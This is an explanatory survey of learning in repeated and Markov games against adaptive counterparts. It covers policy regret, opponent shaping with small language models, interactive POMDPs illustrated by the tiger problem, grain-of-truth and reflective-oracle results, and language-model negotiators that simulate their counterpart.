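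The counterpart in this proof responds to the learner's whole policy, including its choices in states the game never reaches. But the game always passes through the same sequence of states, so a counterpart that saw only the learner's moves could distinguish at most 32 (2⁵) policies in this example. The construction is therefore most relevant to counterparts that can read an agent's code or instructions.

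### Assuming similar responses to similar policies

Nguyen-Tang and Arora rule out secret codes by assuming that the counterpart is *consistent*, meaning that its response in a given state and step may depend only on what the learner's recent policies do in that state and step. In the example, the learner then has to estimate only 100 responses, one for each combination of 5 steps, 10 states and 2 actions.

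When the counterpart reacts only to the current policy, the algorithm counts how often each response and each change of state occurs. It then estimates the highest reward each policy could plausibly earn given the data so far, and plays the policy with the highest estimate. That policy either earns a high reward or produces data that lower its estimate.

When the counterpart has a longer memory, the learner loses some episodes after every change of policy because the counterpart is still reacting to the old one. The learner therefore plays each policy in a long block and discards the first m − 1 episodes, much as the agent testing tit-for-tat ignored the first round of each pair. After each set of experiments, it eliminates the policies that are clearly worse. To use this method, the learner has to know an upper limit on the counterpart's memory.

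Regret of order √T means the average loss halves when the number of episodes quadruples, but the constants are large. Suppose the counterpart also has two actions and reacts only to the current policy. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bound guarantees an average loss below a tenth of the maximum reward only after more than a million episodes. A real learner might do much better, but an agent that meets a counterpart a few dozen times can't rely on this guarantee.

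Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested counterpart has reason to be consistent, since arbitrary responses don't improve its own results. But the definition of consistency excludes some sensible behaviour. Suppose a buyer and seller bargain for two days. A seller that knows the buyer will raise its offer tomorrow should hold out today, while one that knows the buyer will leave should accept. Two buyers who make the same offer today can therefore get different answers, which the definition doesn't allow.

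*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces exact consistency with a smoothness condition, under which a small change in the learner's expected action at a given step can cause only a proportionally small change in the counterpart's response at that step. Regret of order √T is still possible, even if the learner can't see the full state or the counterpart's actions, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The method also works when the counterpart's memory is unlimited but fades geometrically.

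The smoothness assumption doesn't help with the forward-looking seller, because the seller's current response still depends on what the buyer plans to do later. The assumption also excludes the perfectly rational attacker in the patrol game, who switches targets abruptly.

Arora's algorithm plays one policy per block, and the maximum length of a block doubles each time. It ends a block early if the data contradict the model that made the policy look attractive. Without this check, the learner could spend a constant fraction of the game on a bad policy.

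### Competing with a policy that uses the whole history

A learner can also fail because the policy it is compared with is too good. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves this with a game that has one state, two actions for each player and H steps. The learner earns 1 if it matches the counterpart's move in the last step, and 0 otherwise. The counterpart chooses a random sequence of H moves for each episode and reveals it afterwards.

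The learner can only guess, so it earns one half per episode on average. But in hindsight, there is usually a policy that would have predicted the last move of every episode from the moves before it. If H is 20, there are 524,288 possible sequences for the first 19 moves, so in 100 episodes almost certainly no two will share the same sequence. A policy that matches each of these 100 sequences to the last move that followed it would have earned 100, while the learner earns about 50. The regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is of order 2^H.

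Liu, Wang and Jin use external regret, which equals policy regret here because the counterpart ignores the learner. The winning policy only fits the coin flips that occurred, and would do no better than guessing in the next 100 episodes. High regret in this game is a reason to choose a more modest comparison, and doesn't show that the learner missed a pattern it could have used.

The same paper shows that external regret of order √T is possible if the learner is compared only with policies that depend on the current state and step, and the counterpart reveals its policy after each episode. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that such revelations don't help in general with policy regret, since the learner still doesn't know how the counterpart would have responded to a different policy.

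### What remains unsolved

Nguyen-Tang and Arora analyze how much information the learner needs, but not how much computation. Their algorithms search all of the learner's policies for the one with the highest estimated value. In the earlier example, even after estimating all 100 responses, the learner must still search 2⁵⁰ policies. They ask whether a computationally efficient algorithm exists.

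Liu, Wang and Jin prove that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve low regret, even if the learner knows the game and the counterpart picks at random from a small, known set of policies. But the counterpart in their proof changes policy between episodes, so the result doesn't settle the question for counterparts that follow a fixed rule.

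Nguyen-Tang and Arora also don't know the weakest condition on the counterpart that makes learning possible. When the counterpart remembers more than one episode, their regret bound grows if some situations are rare. If the learner can reach a situation only once in 10,000 episodes, the bound's main term is 100 times as large as if the situation came up in every episode. They suspect that some such increase is unavoidable but haven't proved it. Arora's later bound has no explicit term for rare situations, but it assumes that every possible course of play has some minimum probability.

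All these bounds grow with the number of states and actions, so they are of little use for conversations, where both numbers are enormous. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suggest that neural networks might avoid this problem, but their guarantees don't cover neural networks.

### Shaping a counterpart that is learning

A counterpart that learns from each game changes its response rule over time. An agent can try to exploit this by choosing moves partly for their effect on what the counterpart learns, which researchers call *opponent shaping*.

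LOLA, an early method that Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, calculates how the agent's behaviour will affect the counterpart's next learning step. Two LOLA agents can learn to play tit-for-tat with each other. But LOLA requires the counterpart's learning rule, relies on noisy calculations and predicts only one learning step ahead. Later methods treat the counterpart's whole learning process as a longer game, and the agent learns by trial and error what influences that process.

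Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with about 2 billion parameters, and each chose its move by generating a single token. Training went like this:

1. The players completed an episode of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel.
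2. The counterpart, an ordinary learner, updated its weights to increase its reward per episode. It saw only the rules and the previous round's moves.
3. After five such episodes, the shaper updated its own weights to increase its total reward over all five. It also saw a running count of every outcome so far, which continued across the counterpart's updates.

The researchers then had each trained pair play 100 games of 20 rounds and repeated the shaping experiments with five random seeds. Their prisoner's dilemma awards 4 points for defecting against a cooperator, instead of 5. The table shows average points per round.

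| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting almost every time while its counterpart kept cooperating. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady long enough to keep the counterpart cooperating, and then cut back further.

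Shaping benefited both sides when their interests were closer. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, but a player that hunts it alone gets nothing. Ordinary learners usually settled for hunting hare, which was safer, while pairs with a shaper learned to hunt stag. In the last game, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and both players learned to cooperate.

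The shaper's extra information didn't explain its success. When the researchers gave an ordinary learner a count of outcomes within each episode, it still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, the learner outscored its opponent 2.60 to 1.38, but it lost 1.00 to 3.00 when the researchers changed the opponent's action labels, which changed how the opponent played at the start.

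But the exploited counterparts were poor learners. They could have earned at least 1 a round in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and averaged 0 in matching pennies by choosing at random. Smooth fictitious play would do about that well in the long run, because its average external regret goes to zero. An agent that keeps its external regret low may miss out on cooperation with tit-for-tat, but a shaper can't hold its payoff to 0.10 a round indefinitely.

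Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation. The training also took tens of thousands of rounds against a counterpart that kept updating its weights. A deployed agent with fixed weights can't be shaped this way, although a shaper might be able to influence what the agent stores in memory.

### Do language models respond consistently?

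The same experiments provide indirect evidence on whether language models respond similarly to similar policies. To test shapers against different counterparts, the researchers changed the labels for the counterpart's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the labels but not the payoffs moved the counterpart's initial probability of cooperating between about 25% and 75%.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora's results also cover approximate consistency, but with extra regret in every episode, proportional to the largest difference between the logarithms of the response probabilities. Going from 25% to 75% is a difference of about 1.1. A learner can lose at most 1 in a one-step game, so the guarantee is worthless when responses vary that much.

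This is probably too pessimistic for a typical case. The researchers looked for labels that produced different behaviour, and larger models may be less sensitive to them. They also changed the counterpart's instructions, whereas consistency is about how the counterpart responds to the learner's policy. The experiment still suggests that a model's reply to an offer could depend on the wording as well as the price.

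A designer could restore consistency by treating every wording as a separate action, but the learner would then have many more responses to estimate. With 1,000 ways to phrase each of the two actions in the earlier example, the number rises from 100 to 100,000, and it rises further if the state includes the conversation so far. Grouping phrases with the same meaning keeps the number small, but only works if the counterpart responds to them the same way. A designer with access to the counterpart's model can check this before deployment by rewording the same offer and comparing the replies.

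The other assumptions can fail too. A language-model agent that keeps notes on its partners may punish one indefinitely for a past action, and its response rule can change suddenly if its operator edits its instructions or replaces the underlying model.

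## Two agents that model each other: the tiger problem

A counterpart may also be trying to predict what the agent will do. The counterpart's next move then depends on what it expects from the agent and on observations the agent can't see. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) studies this situation with a two-player version of the tiger problem, a standard exercise in planning under uncertainty.

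A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. On each turn, an agent can open a door or listen. It gains 10 for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. With one turn left, an agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. After one growl it is 85% sure, so opening the other door would lose 6.5 on average. After two growls from the same side it is 97% sure, and opening the other door would gain 6.7 on average.

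The second agent plays the same game with the same doors. The agents can't see each other, but each hears a creak from the left door, a creak from the right door or silence, and this signal matches the other agent's action 90% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door for the next turn, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. The other agent's actions don't otherwise affect an agent's payoff, but an agent that has heard two growls needs to know whether the other agent opened a door between the first growl and the second.

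### What the agent keeps track of

The one-player game is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem in which the agent can't see the state directly and maintains a belief about it. A designer could add the second player as noise, such as a fixed 10% chance per turn that each door opens. An *interactive* POMDP (I-POMDP) instead includes a model of the counterpart in the state, so the agent's belief covers pairs of a tiger position and a counterpart model. The model includes the counterpart's payoffs, its hearing, how far ahead it plans and its own belief about the tiger.

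Models can contain further models. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the tiger and treats the counterpart as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the counterpart, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on.

### One belief update

Suppose a level-1 agent doesn't know where the tiger is, and knows that the counterpart doesn't know either. The agent listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. It updates its belief in three steps:

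1. It predicts the counterpart's action by solving the counterpart's planning problem. A player that is 50% sure should listen, so the agent predicts that the counterpart listened and the tiger stayed where it was.
2. It updates the counterpart's belief. The counterpart also heard a growl, but the agent doesn't know from which side. A growl from the left would make the counterpart 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and one from the right would make it 15% sure. If the tiger is on the left, the counterpart heard it there with probability 0.85, so the first row of the table starts at 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425.
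3. It reweights each possibility by its own observation. A left growl with silence has a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. The agent multiplies by these numbers and divides by the total, which is 0.45.

| Tiger | Counterpart's belief in "left" | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 85% | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
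| left | 15% | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 85% | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 15% | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The agent is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5% sure that the counterpart leans the same way.

In general, let b(s, m) be the agent's belief that the state is s and the counterpart's model is m. After the counterpart takes some action a and the agent observes o, the new belief is

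b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(a | m) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(o | s′, a) × P(m′ | m, a, s′),

where the sum runs over the old states, the old models and the counterpart's actions. (The agent's own action also affects these probabilities, but the formula leaves it out for brevity.) The last factor is the probability that the counterpart makes an observation that turns model m into m′.

Silence made no difference in the example because the agent had only one model of its counterpart, which predicted listening. Suppose the agent also had a second, equally likely model, in which the counterpart was confident enough to open the right-hand door. Silence is 18 times as likely after listening as after opening a door, so it would raise the agent's belief in the listening model from 50% to about 95%. A creak from the right would lower that belief to about 5%, and the agent should then disregard the old growls.

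Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi analyze a three-turn game in which the agent starts with no idea what its counterpart believes. They calculate that after one growl from the left and silence, the agent expects the counterpart to listen on the next turn with probability 96.6%. Under the noise model, this probability is always 80%. If an agent is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left and hears a second growl there, it becomes 95.3% sure under the noise model and 96.7% sure under the better prediction, leaving creaks aside. The expected payoff from opening the right door is then 4.8 under the noise model and 6.4 under the better prediction. This comparison assumes the counterpart plans as modeled. An agent with a wrong model could rely too heavily on growls it heard before the tiger moved.

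### How nesting multiplies the work

To predict a single action, the agent has to solve the counterpart's planning problem. If it considers M models at each level and reasons to depth L, it has to solve on the order of M^L such problems. With 10 models, it has to solve about 10 problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. With 100 models, it has to solve about a million at level 3.

The number of models also grows during play. The counterpart can make six observations per turn (two growls times three creak signals), so one model can become six after one turn and about 60 million after ten. In the tiger problem, many of these models are identical because the order of the growls often doesn't matter, but this need not be true in other games. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) distinguishes three sources of computational difficulty: the size of the space of beliefs, the number of possible future histories,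 and nested reasoning, which makes the other two worse.

Each planning problem can be very hard on its own. A plan for three turns specifies one first action, one action after each of 6 possible observations, and one after each of 36 pairs of observations. With three actions available at each point, there are 3⁴³ plans, or about 330 billion billion. An algorithm can skip most of them in a game this simple, but not in every game. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon planning in POMDPs is *PSPACE-complete* if the number of turns is no greater than the number of states. That makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

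Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that I-POMDPs with a fixed depth are PSPACE-hard when the number of turns is finite. With infinitely many turns they are undecidable, so no program can find the exact optimum in every case. Approximate plans are still computable if later payoffs count for less. If payoffs lose 10% of their value per turn and never exceed 100, planning 66 turns ahead brings the error below 1, although planning that far can take an enormous amount of computation.

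### Best responses to simple machines

The problem is easier if the counterpart is a known *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed list of internal states that determine its moves. Tit-for-tat is an automaton with two states. An agent that knows the automaton can work out its current state from the history of play and compute a best response in polynomial time. Three results from the economics literature show that this advantage is easily lost.

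Itzhak Gilboa proved in 1988 that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of counterparts with known automata, but is NP-hard if that number can grow with the size of the problem. NP-hard problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Twenty counterparts with two states each have about a million combinations of states.

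Elchanan Ben-Porath showed in 1990 that a best response can be hard to compute even against one counterpart. If the counterpart draws its automaton from a finite list with known probabilities, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a best response in every case unless P = NP. An HBA agent faces this problem when its types are automata. Suppose every automaton on the list defects for 30 rounds and then cooperates forever if the agent has met at least one of three conditions, such as defecting in round 4, cooperating in round 9 or defecting in round 17. Each automaton has different conditions, and the agent can't tell the automata apart until the 30 rounds are over. It therefore needs a single sequence of moves that gets as many of them as possible to cooperate, which is a version of satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. More observations before the game wouldn't help, because the agent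 already knows the list and the probabilities.

Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1992 that finding an agent's best response to a known automaton is NP-complete when the agent must itself be an automaton with at most a given number of states. Limiting the size of the agent's policy therefore makes a good policy harder to find.

### Sampling and limited depth

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) uses an *interactive particle filter* to reduce the computation needed for belief updates. The filter represents the agent's belief by N samples, each with a position for the tiger and a possible belief of the counterpart. For each sample, it solves the counterpart's planning problem and draws one of the counterpart's best actions and a new position for the tiger. It then makes a copy of the sample for each observation the counterpart could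 have made, and weights the copies by the probability of both agents' observations. It draws N new samples from the weighted copies. At level 2, the counterpart's belief within each sample is itself a set of N samples, so the filter calls itself to update that belief.

On a 1.7 GHz Pentium IV, the filter took 0.33 seconds to update a level-1 belief in the tiger problem using 1,000 samples. A method that used a regular grid of 1,000 points took 85 seconds. At level 2, the filter took nearly 12 minutes and the grid method took 77 minutes. Going from level 1 to level 2 made the filter about 2,100 times slower. A faster computer would shorten these times, but the number of samples would still grow exponentially with depth.

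Sampling also makes the plans less accurate. In the three-turn tiger problem, the worst plan from 100 samples earned 4.39 less than the optimum on average, and the worst from 1,000 samples earned 2.76 less. These losses are substantial in a game with a prize of 10, but much smaller than the proven limits on the error, which were 120.9 and 77.6. The sampling error in those limits shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples.

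The proof covers only level 1. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz doubt that a useful limit can be found for deeper levels, because a small error in the counterpart's estimated belief can completely change its predicted action. With one turn left, for example, a player that is 89% sure where the tiger is will listen, but one that is 91% sure will open a door. The filter also doesn't reduce the number of possible plans, so they use a second approximation that plans only for a random sample of likely observations.

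Limiting the depth saves much more, but the agent then can't anticipate a counterpart that reasons more deeply than it assumes. For example, in *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose a level-0 mismatcher always shows heads. A level-1 matcher then shows heads, a level-2 mismatcher shows tails, a level-3 matcher shows tails, and a level-4 mismatcher shows heads again. This cycle repeats at higher levels, so adding levels never settles which coin to show. The level-3 matcher always beats the level-2 mismatcher but always loses to the level-4 mismatcher.

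### Why prediction and best response can conflict

Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove this difficulty. Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee holds if each agent initially assigns some probability to the other's actual policy, a condition called a *grain of truth*. But each agent's policy is a best response to its belief about the other, so the beliefs must already include the policies that result from them.

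*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows how this can fail. In an example from Nachbar's 1996 working paper, both players of matching pennies think the other is using one of three policies, which are always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss every round. Each player can learn to predict any of the three. But a best response has to use what the player learns, and none of the three policies does. One best response for the matcher is to show either side in the first round and then keep showing whatever the mismatcher showed in that round. The mismatcher can likewise keep showing the opposite of the matcher's first choice.

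Suppose both start with heads. From the second round on, the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails, so the matcher loses every round. The matcher has seen one head followed only by tails, which rules out both constant policies. It is therefore certain that the mismatcher is tossing a fair coin. Against a fair coin every choice is equally good, so the matcher has no reason to change.

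Adding policies to the list doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar's theorem concerns infinitely repeated two-player games in which later payoffs count for less and neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. It considers *neutral* sets of policies, which meet these conditions:

- The set doesn't depend on the payoffs, and treats the players and the names of their actions symmetrically.
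- If it contains a policy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped.
- Giving a player more actions doesn't remove policies from the set.
- For every policy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic policy that always picks one of the actions the first might have taken.

The policies that remember only the last few rounds form a neutral set, and so do the policies that a finite program can carry out. Nachbar proves that if the players are sufficiently impatient, no beliefs can ensure both that each player learns to predict play whenever the two use policies from a neutral set and that each player has a best response in that set. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games, this result holds however patient the players are.

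The proof for matching pennies starts by supposing that the matcher has a deterministic best response in the set. Neutrality means that the set also contains the mismatcher policy that beats it every round. If the matcher could learn to predict that policy, it would eventually change its own play and stop losing, so the original policy wouldn't have been a best response. The argument also rules out randomising policies, because one can be a best response only if every deterministic policy it might end up following is one too.

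Nachbar claims only that caution and optimisation don't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction will fail in any particular game. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, rather than every policy in the set. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

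### Uncertain payoffs

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) makes no assumption about the set of policies or how the players learn. Its theorem starts with a finite two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff changes permanently by a small amount drawn independently from a continuous distribution on a short interval around zero. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs. They play the game forever, always maximise their expected payoff exactly, and forecast each other's behaviour only from observed actions.

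If the interval is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. "Learning to predict" means that the average squared difference between the forecast and actual probabilities goes to zero, so occasional bad forecasts don't count as failure.

The proof relies on the fact that a rational player randomises only when its options have exactly equal expected payoffs. Suppose the matcher's payoffs are 1.03 for matching on heads, 0.98 for matching on tails, and −1 otherwise. It is indifferent between heads and tails only if it expects heads with a probability of exactly 198/401, or about 49.4%. After a finite history, the player can have only finitely many different forecasts, and the probability that randomly drawn payoffs make it exactly indifferent under one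 of them is zero. Players who look only one round ahead will therefore almost never randomise. But if both players choose heads or tails with certainty and both forecast correctly, the one who is about to lose would switch. Foster and Young spend most of the proof extending this argument to players who plan for the future.

The theorem doesn't cover players who randomise when two actions are almost equally good, as in smooth fictitious play. An outside observer may also see regularities that the players can't use. For example, two players using ordinary fictitious play in matching pennies each show heads half the time in the long run, as in equilibrium, although neither randomises.

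### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, construct a large set of policies that contains its own best responses. They give every agent access to a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle.

A program that predicts another by running it never finishes if the other is also running the first. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that even a perfect predictor would lead to a paradox, because a program could use it to predict its own output and then do the opposite. The paper's oracle avoids this by sometimes answering at random. When an agent queries whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, but may randomise if it is exactly p. Suppose the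 contrary program queries whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the random answer is allowed. The mismatcher in matching pennies reaches the same solution by playing heads and tails equally often.

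The set consists of every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable policies. An agent can spread its initial belief over the whole set. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that the best response to such a belief is computable with the oracle, so it belongs to the set and other agents can assign it a positive probability. Each agent therefore has a grain of truth, even when the others are equally powerful.

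Nachbar's theorem still holds, so the set of policies can't be neutral. By his argument, the best responses in matching pennies must randomise, and the set must leave out the deterministic policies that would result from fixing those responses' random choices in advance. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't conflict with the construction either, because their payoffs can take uncountably many values, and no belief can give a positive probability to each of uncountably many policies.

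A grain of truth is not always enough when the agents also don't know the rules of the game, because an agent may never try the actions that would reveal those rules. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein address this with *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent occasionally draws one hypothesis at random according to its current belief and acts as if it were true. They prove that such agents come arbitrarily close to equilibrium play in any computable game.

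No program can implement a reflective oracle. The closest substitute is a program that keeps revising its answers so that they converge to the correct ones. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that this is possible for at least one reflective oracle, which makes that oracle *limit-computable*. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops this approach further for known and unknown games. But such a program has no general way to tell how close its current answer is, so an agent that has to move by a deadline can't know whether its prediction is accurate.

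## Language-model negotiators that simulate the other side

Fictitious play needs a list of the counterpart's possible actions, and a conversation doesn't provide one. But a language model can write plausible messages for either side, so an agent can use it to test an offer before making it. Liu and colleagues at Google Research and the University of Maryland built negotiating agents that simulate the rest of the negotiation before sending a message, with a second model playing the counterpart.

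### Two negotiation games

In the *buyer-seller game*, a seller with a production cost of 43 bargains with a buyer who can spend up to 63. Neither knows the other's figure. Any deal gives them a combined gain of 20, which a price of 53 splits evenly. Without a deal, both get nothing.

In the *resource-exchange game*, one agent has 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other has 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each values the resource it has plenty of at 0.5 a unit and the scarce one at 2.5. If they swap 25 units of X for 25 of Y, each gains 50. But the first agent could gain 60 by giving only 5 units of X for the 25 of Y, which would leave the other no better off. The agents therefore have to cooperate while competing over the terms.

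An episode lasts up to ten turns. On each turn, an agent makes a formal move, such as a proposal or an acceptance, and can add a free-form message. The same two agents play many episodes and can use the record of earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues prove that no fixed policy in these games is best against every counterpart. For any policy, they find the opening message it is least likely to send, then construct a counterpart that accepts any harmless proposal that comes with this message and otherwise ends the talks. If there are 1,000 possible messages, the policy has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the right one, so on average it earns at most a thousandth of what an agent that knew the right message would earn.

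An experiment with seven sets of instructions is more informative, because real counterparts rarely have passwords. Liu and colleagues told the model, for example, to fake desperation, insult the other side, insist on fairness or play tit-for-tat. They tried every pairing, and none of the seven sets was consistently best.

They also tested whether agents improve by remembering past episodes. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, played 20 episodes of the buyer-seller game under each of the 49 pairings. Before each episode, the agents received a list of past prices and rewards and an instruction to reflect and improve. In most pairings, the first agent did about as well in the last five episodes as in the first five. This is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it seems, because the two sides share a fixed total, so a buyer that improved would earn no more against a seller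 that improved just as much.

### From smooth fictitious play to simulated talks

The method is based on smooth fictitious play. In round t, an agent using that rule picks the action a with the highest value of

(average reward a would have earned in the past t − 1 rounds) + η × ε(a),

where ε(a) is a new random number for each action and η shrinks as 1/√t. The first term equals the expected reward of a against the counterpart's observed action frequencies.

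After seven flexible days out of ten in the toy bicycle game, the average rewards are 14 for $55 and 10 for $65, or 0.7 and 0.5 if the maximum reward of 20 counts as 1. With Gaussian noise and η equal to 1/√t, the buyer still offers $65 about a third of the time. Once the seller has been flexible on 700 days out of 1,000, the buyer offers $65 only about four times in a million. The buyer is therefore hard to anticipate early on and gives up very little reward later. The full limit on its external regret is of order √(T × log|A|), where |A| is the number of possible actions.

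A conversation offers almost nothing to count and far too many possible messages to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the count with a model that imitates the counterpart, and the comparison with a short list of candidates. On each of its turns, the agent does the following:

1. It reviews the earlier episodes, proposes five different strategies and writes a message for each.
2. It gives a second model the rules and the negotiation history, with instructions to summarise the counterpart's habits and then answer as the counterpart would.
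3. It simulates the rest of the episode after each candidate message. The first model writes the agent's later messages and the second writes the counterpart's.
4. It sends the candidate that led to the highest average reward. After the real counterpart replies, it starts again from step 1.

For example, suppose the seller asks for 58 and the buyer simulates three candidate replies. If the buyer offers 48 and holds firm, the simulated seller agrees to 51, for a profit of 12. If the buyer proposes meeting halfway between 48 and 58, the profit is 10. If the buyer threatens to leave, the simulated seller ends the talks. The buyer sends the first reply, which has the highest simulated profit.

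The second model is also told to assume the best outcome for the agent when it is unsure how the counterpart would respond. For example, if a buyer has always paid 55, the record doesn't show whether the seller would take 48. An optimistic simulation assumes that it would, so the buyer tries 48 and finds out. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm also explores by being optimistic, but it calculates how optimistic to be from the amount of data. Liu and colleagues rely on one sentence in a prompt that also asks for a strictly authentic simulation. None of their reported comparisons removes that sentence alone, so they don't show how much it helps. Optimism could also hurt the buyer, since a seller that walks away from a low offer leaves the buyer with nothing.

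The simulations stop at the end of the current episode, so they can't show how an offer affects later episodes. The reactor in the toy game concedes only on the day after a low offer. Optimism might lead the buyer to try $55 once, but the seller would refuse that day, and the refusal would make low offers look worse in later simulations.

### Why the regret bound doesn't carry over

The √T guarantee requires calculations this agent doesn't perform. Smooth fictitious play uses exact frequencies and considers every action. The agent instead relies on an imitation that may be inaccurate and is deliberately optimistic, and it considers only five messages, which may not include the best one. It adds no noise because Liu and colleagues found that the randomness in the models' answers was enough in practice, but nothing ensures that this randomness shrinks at the rate the guarantee requires. The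 theorem is also limited to games in which each side makes one move per round, and the agent's conversations have ten turns.

Even if the bound applied, it would be too loose to be useful for 20 episodes. With 50-word messages and a 10,000-word vocabulary, log|A| is about 460 and √(20 × 460) is about 96, but an agent whose reward is at most 1 per episode can't lose more than 20 in total.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, for any policy the agent might follow, the average simulated reward differs from the average real reward by at most the sum of the imitation's errors over the counterpart's remaining turns. They measure the error at each turn by *total variation*, the largest difference between the real and imitated probabilities for any set of replies.

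They also state that the policy that does best against the imitation loses at most this sum against the real counterpart, but the limit should be twice the sum. Suppose the counterpart would accept one offer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and the imitation gives both a probability of 0.5. The error is 0.1 for each offer, but if the agent breaks the tie by choosing the second offer, it loses 0.2.

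This theorem is also hard to use. Two models rarely word a reply identically, so the total variation between them is close to 1 even when they would agree on every price. A designer could compare only prices and acceptances, but with an error of 0.1 at each of the counterpart's five turns, the theorem would still allow the agent to lose its entire reward.

### What the simulations add

Liu and colleagues tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 against a Gemini 2.5 Flash counterpart that remembered earlier episodes. The table shows how much each version gained over the same model without additions. Each number is an average of six of their results, across three models and two roles or starting positions. Liu and colleagues don't state the unit, which is probably a percentage of the available reward.

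| Version | Buyer-seller | Resource exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| A model judges the candidates without simulating | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Simulation, but without proposing distinct strategies first | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| One long answer that contains all the simulations | 3.4 | 0.7 |

In the buyer-seller game, removing the distinct strategies hurt performance more than removing the simulations. Simulating five candidates can't help much if they are all minor variations on the same offer. Liu and colleagues confirmed that separate strategies produced more varied messages and prices.

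The full method performed best in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though some margins were tiny. As a seller, for example, Claude gained 2.80 with distinct strategies and 2.78 without them. Asking the model to think for longer was less reliable. Among models moving first in the resource exchange, Claude gained 27.5 with longer thinking, close to the 30.7 it gained with the full method, but Qwen did 7.2 worse than with no additions.

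Liu and colleagues also checked the imitation more directly by running the same candidates against the real counterpart. As the history grew, the candidate that did best in simulation more often did best in the real runs too. This is good evidence that the second model learns something about the particular counterpart and doesn't just imitate a generic negotiator.

In the buyer-seller game, extra profit for one side reduces the other's, unless it comes from a deal that would otherwise have failed. In the resource exchange, the agents' combined gain was highest when both used the method. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models, more capable agents also raised the combined gain, but they took more from weaker counterparts.

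### The cost of looking ahead

The number of simulated turns per move is the number of candidate messages, times the number of simulations of each, times the number of turns left. If an agent moves second in a ten-turn episode, eight turns remain after its first message, so simulating each of five candidates once takes 40 turns. Its later moves take 30, 20, 10 and 0. A full-length episode therefore needs 100 simulated turns, plus the work of writing the candidates, while an agent that doesn't simulate writes only five messages.

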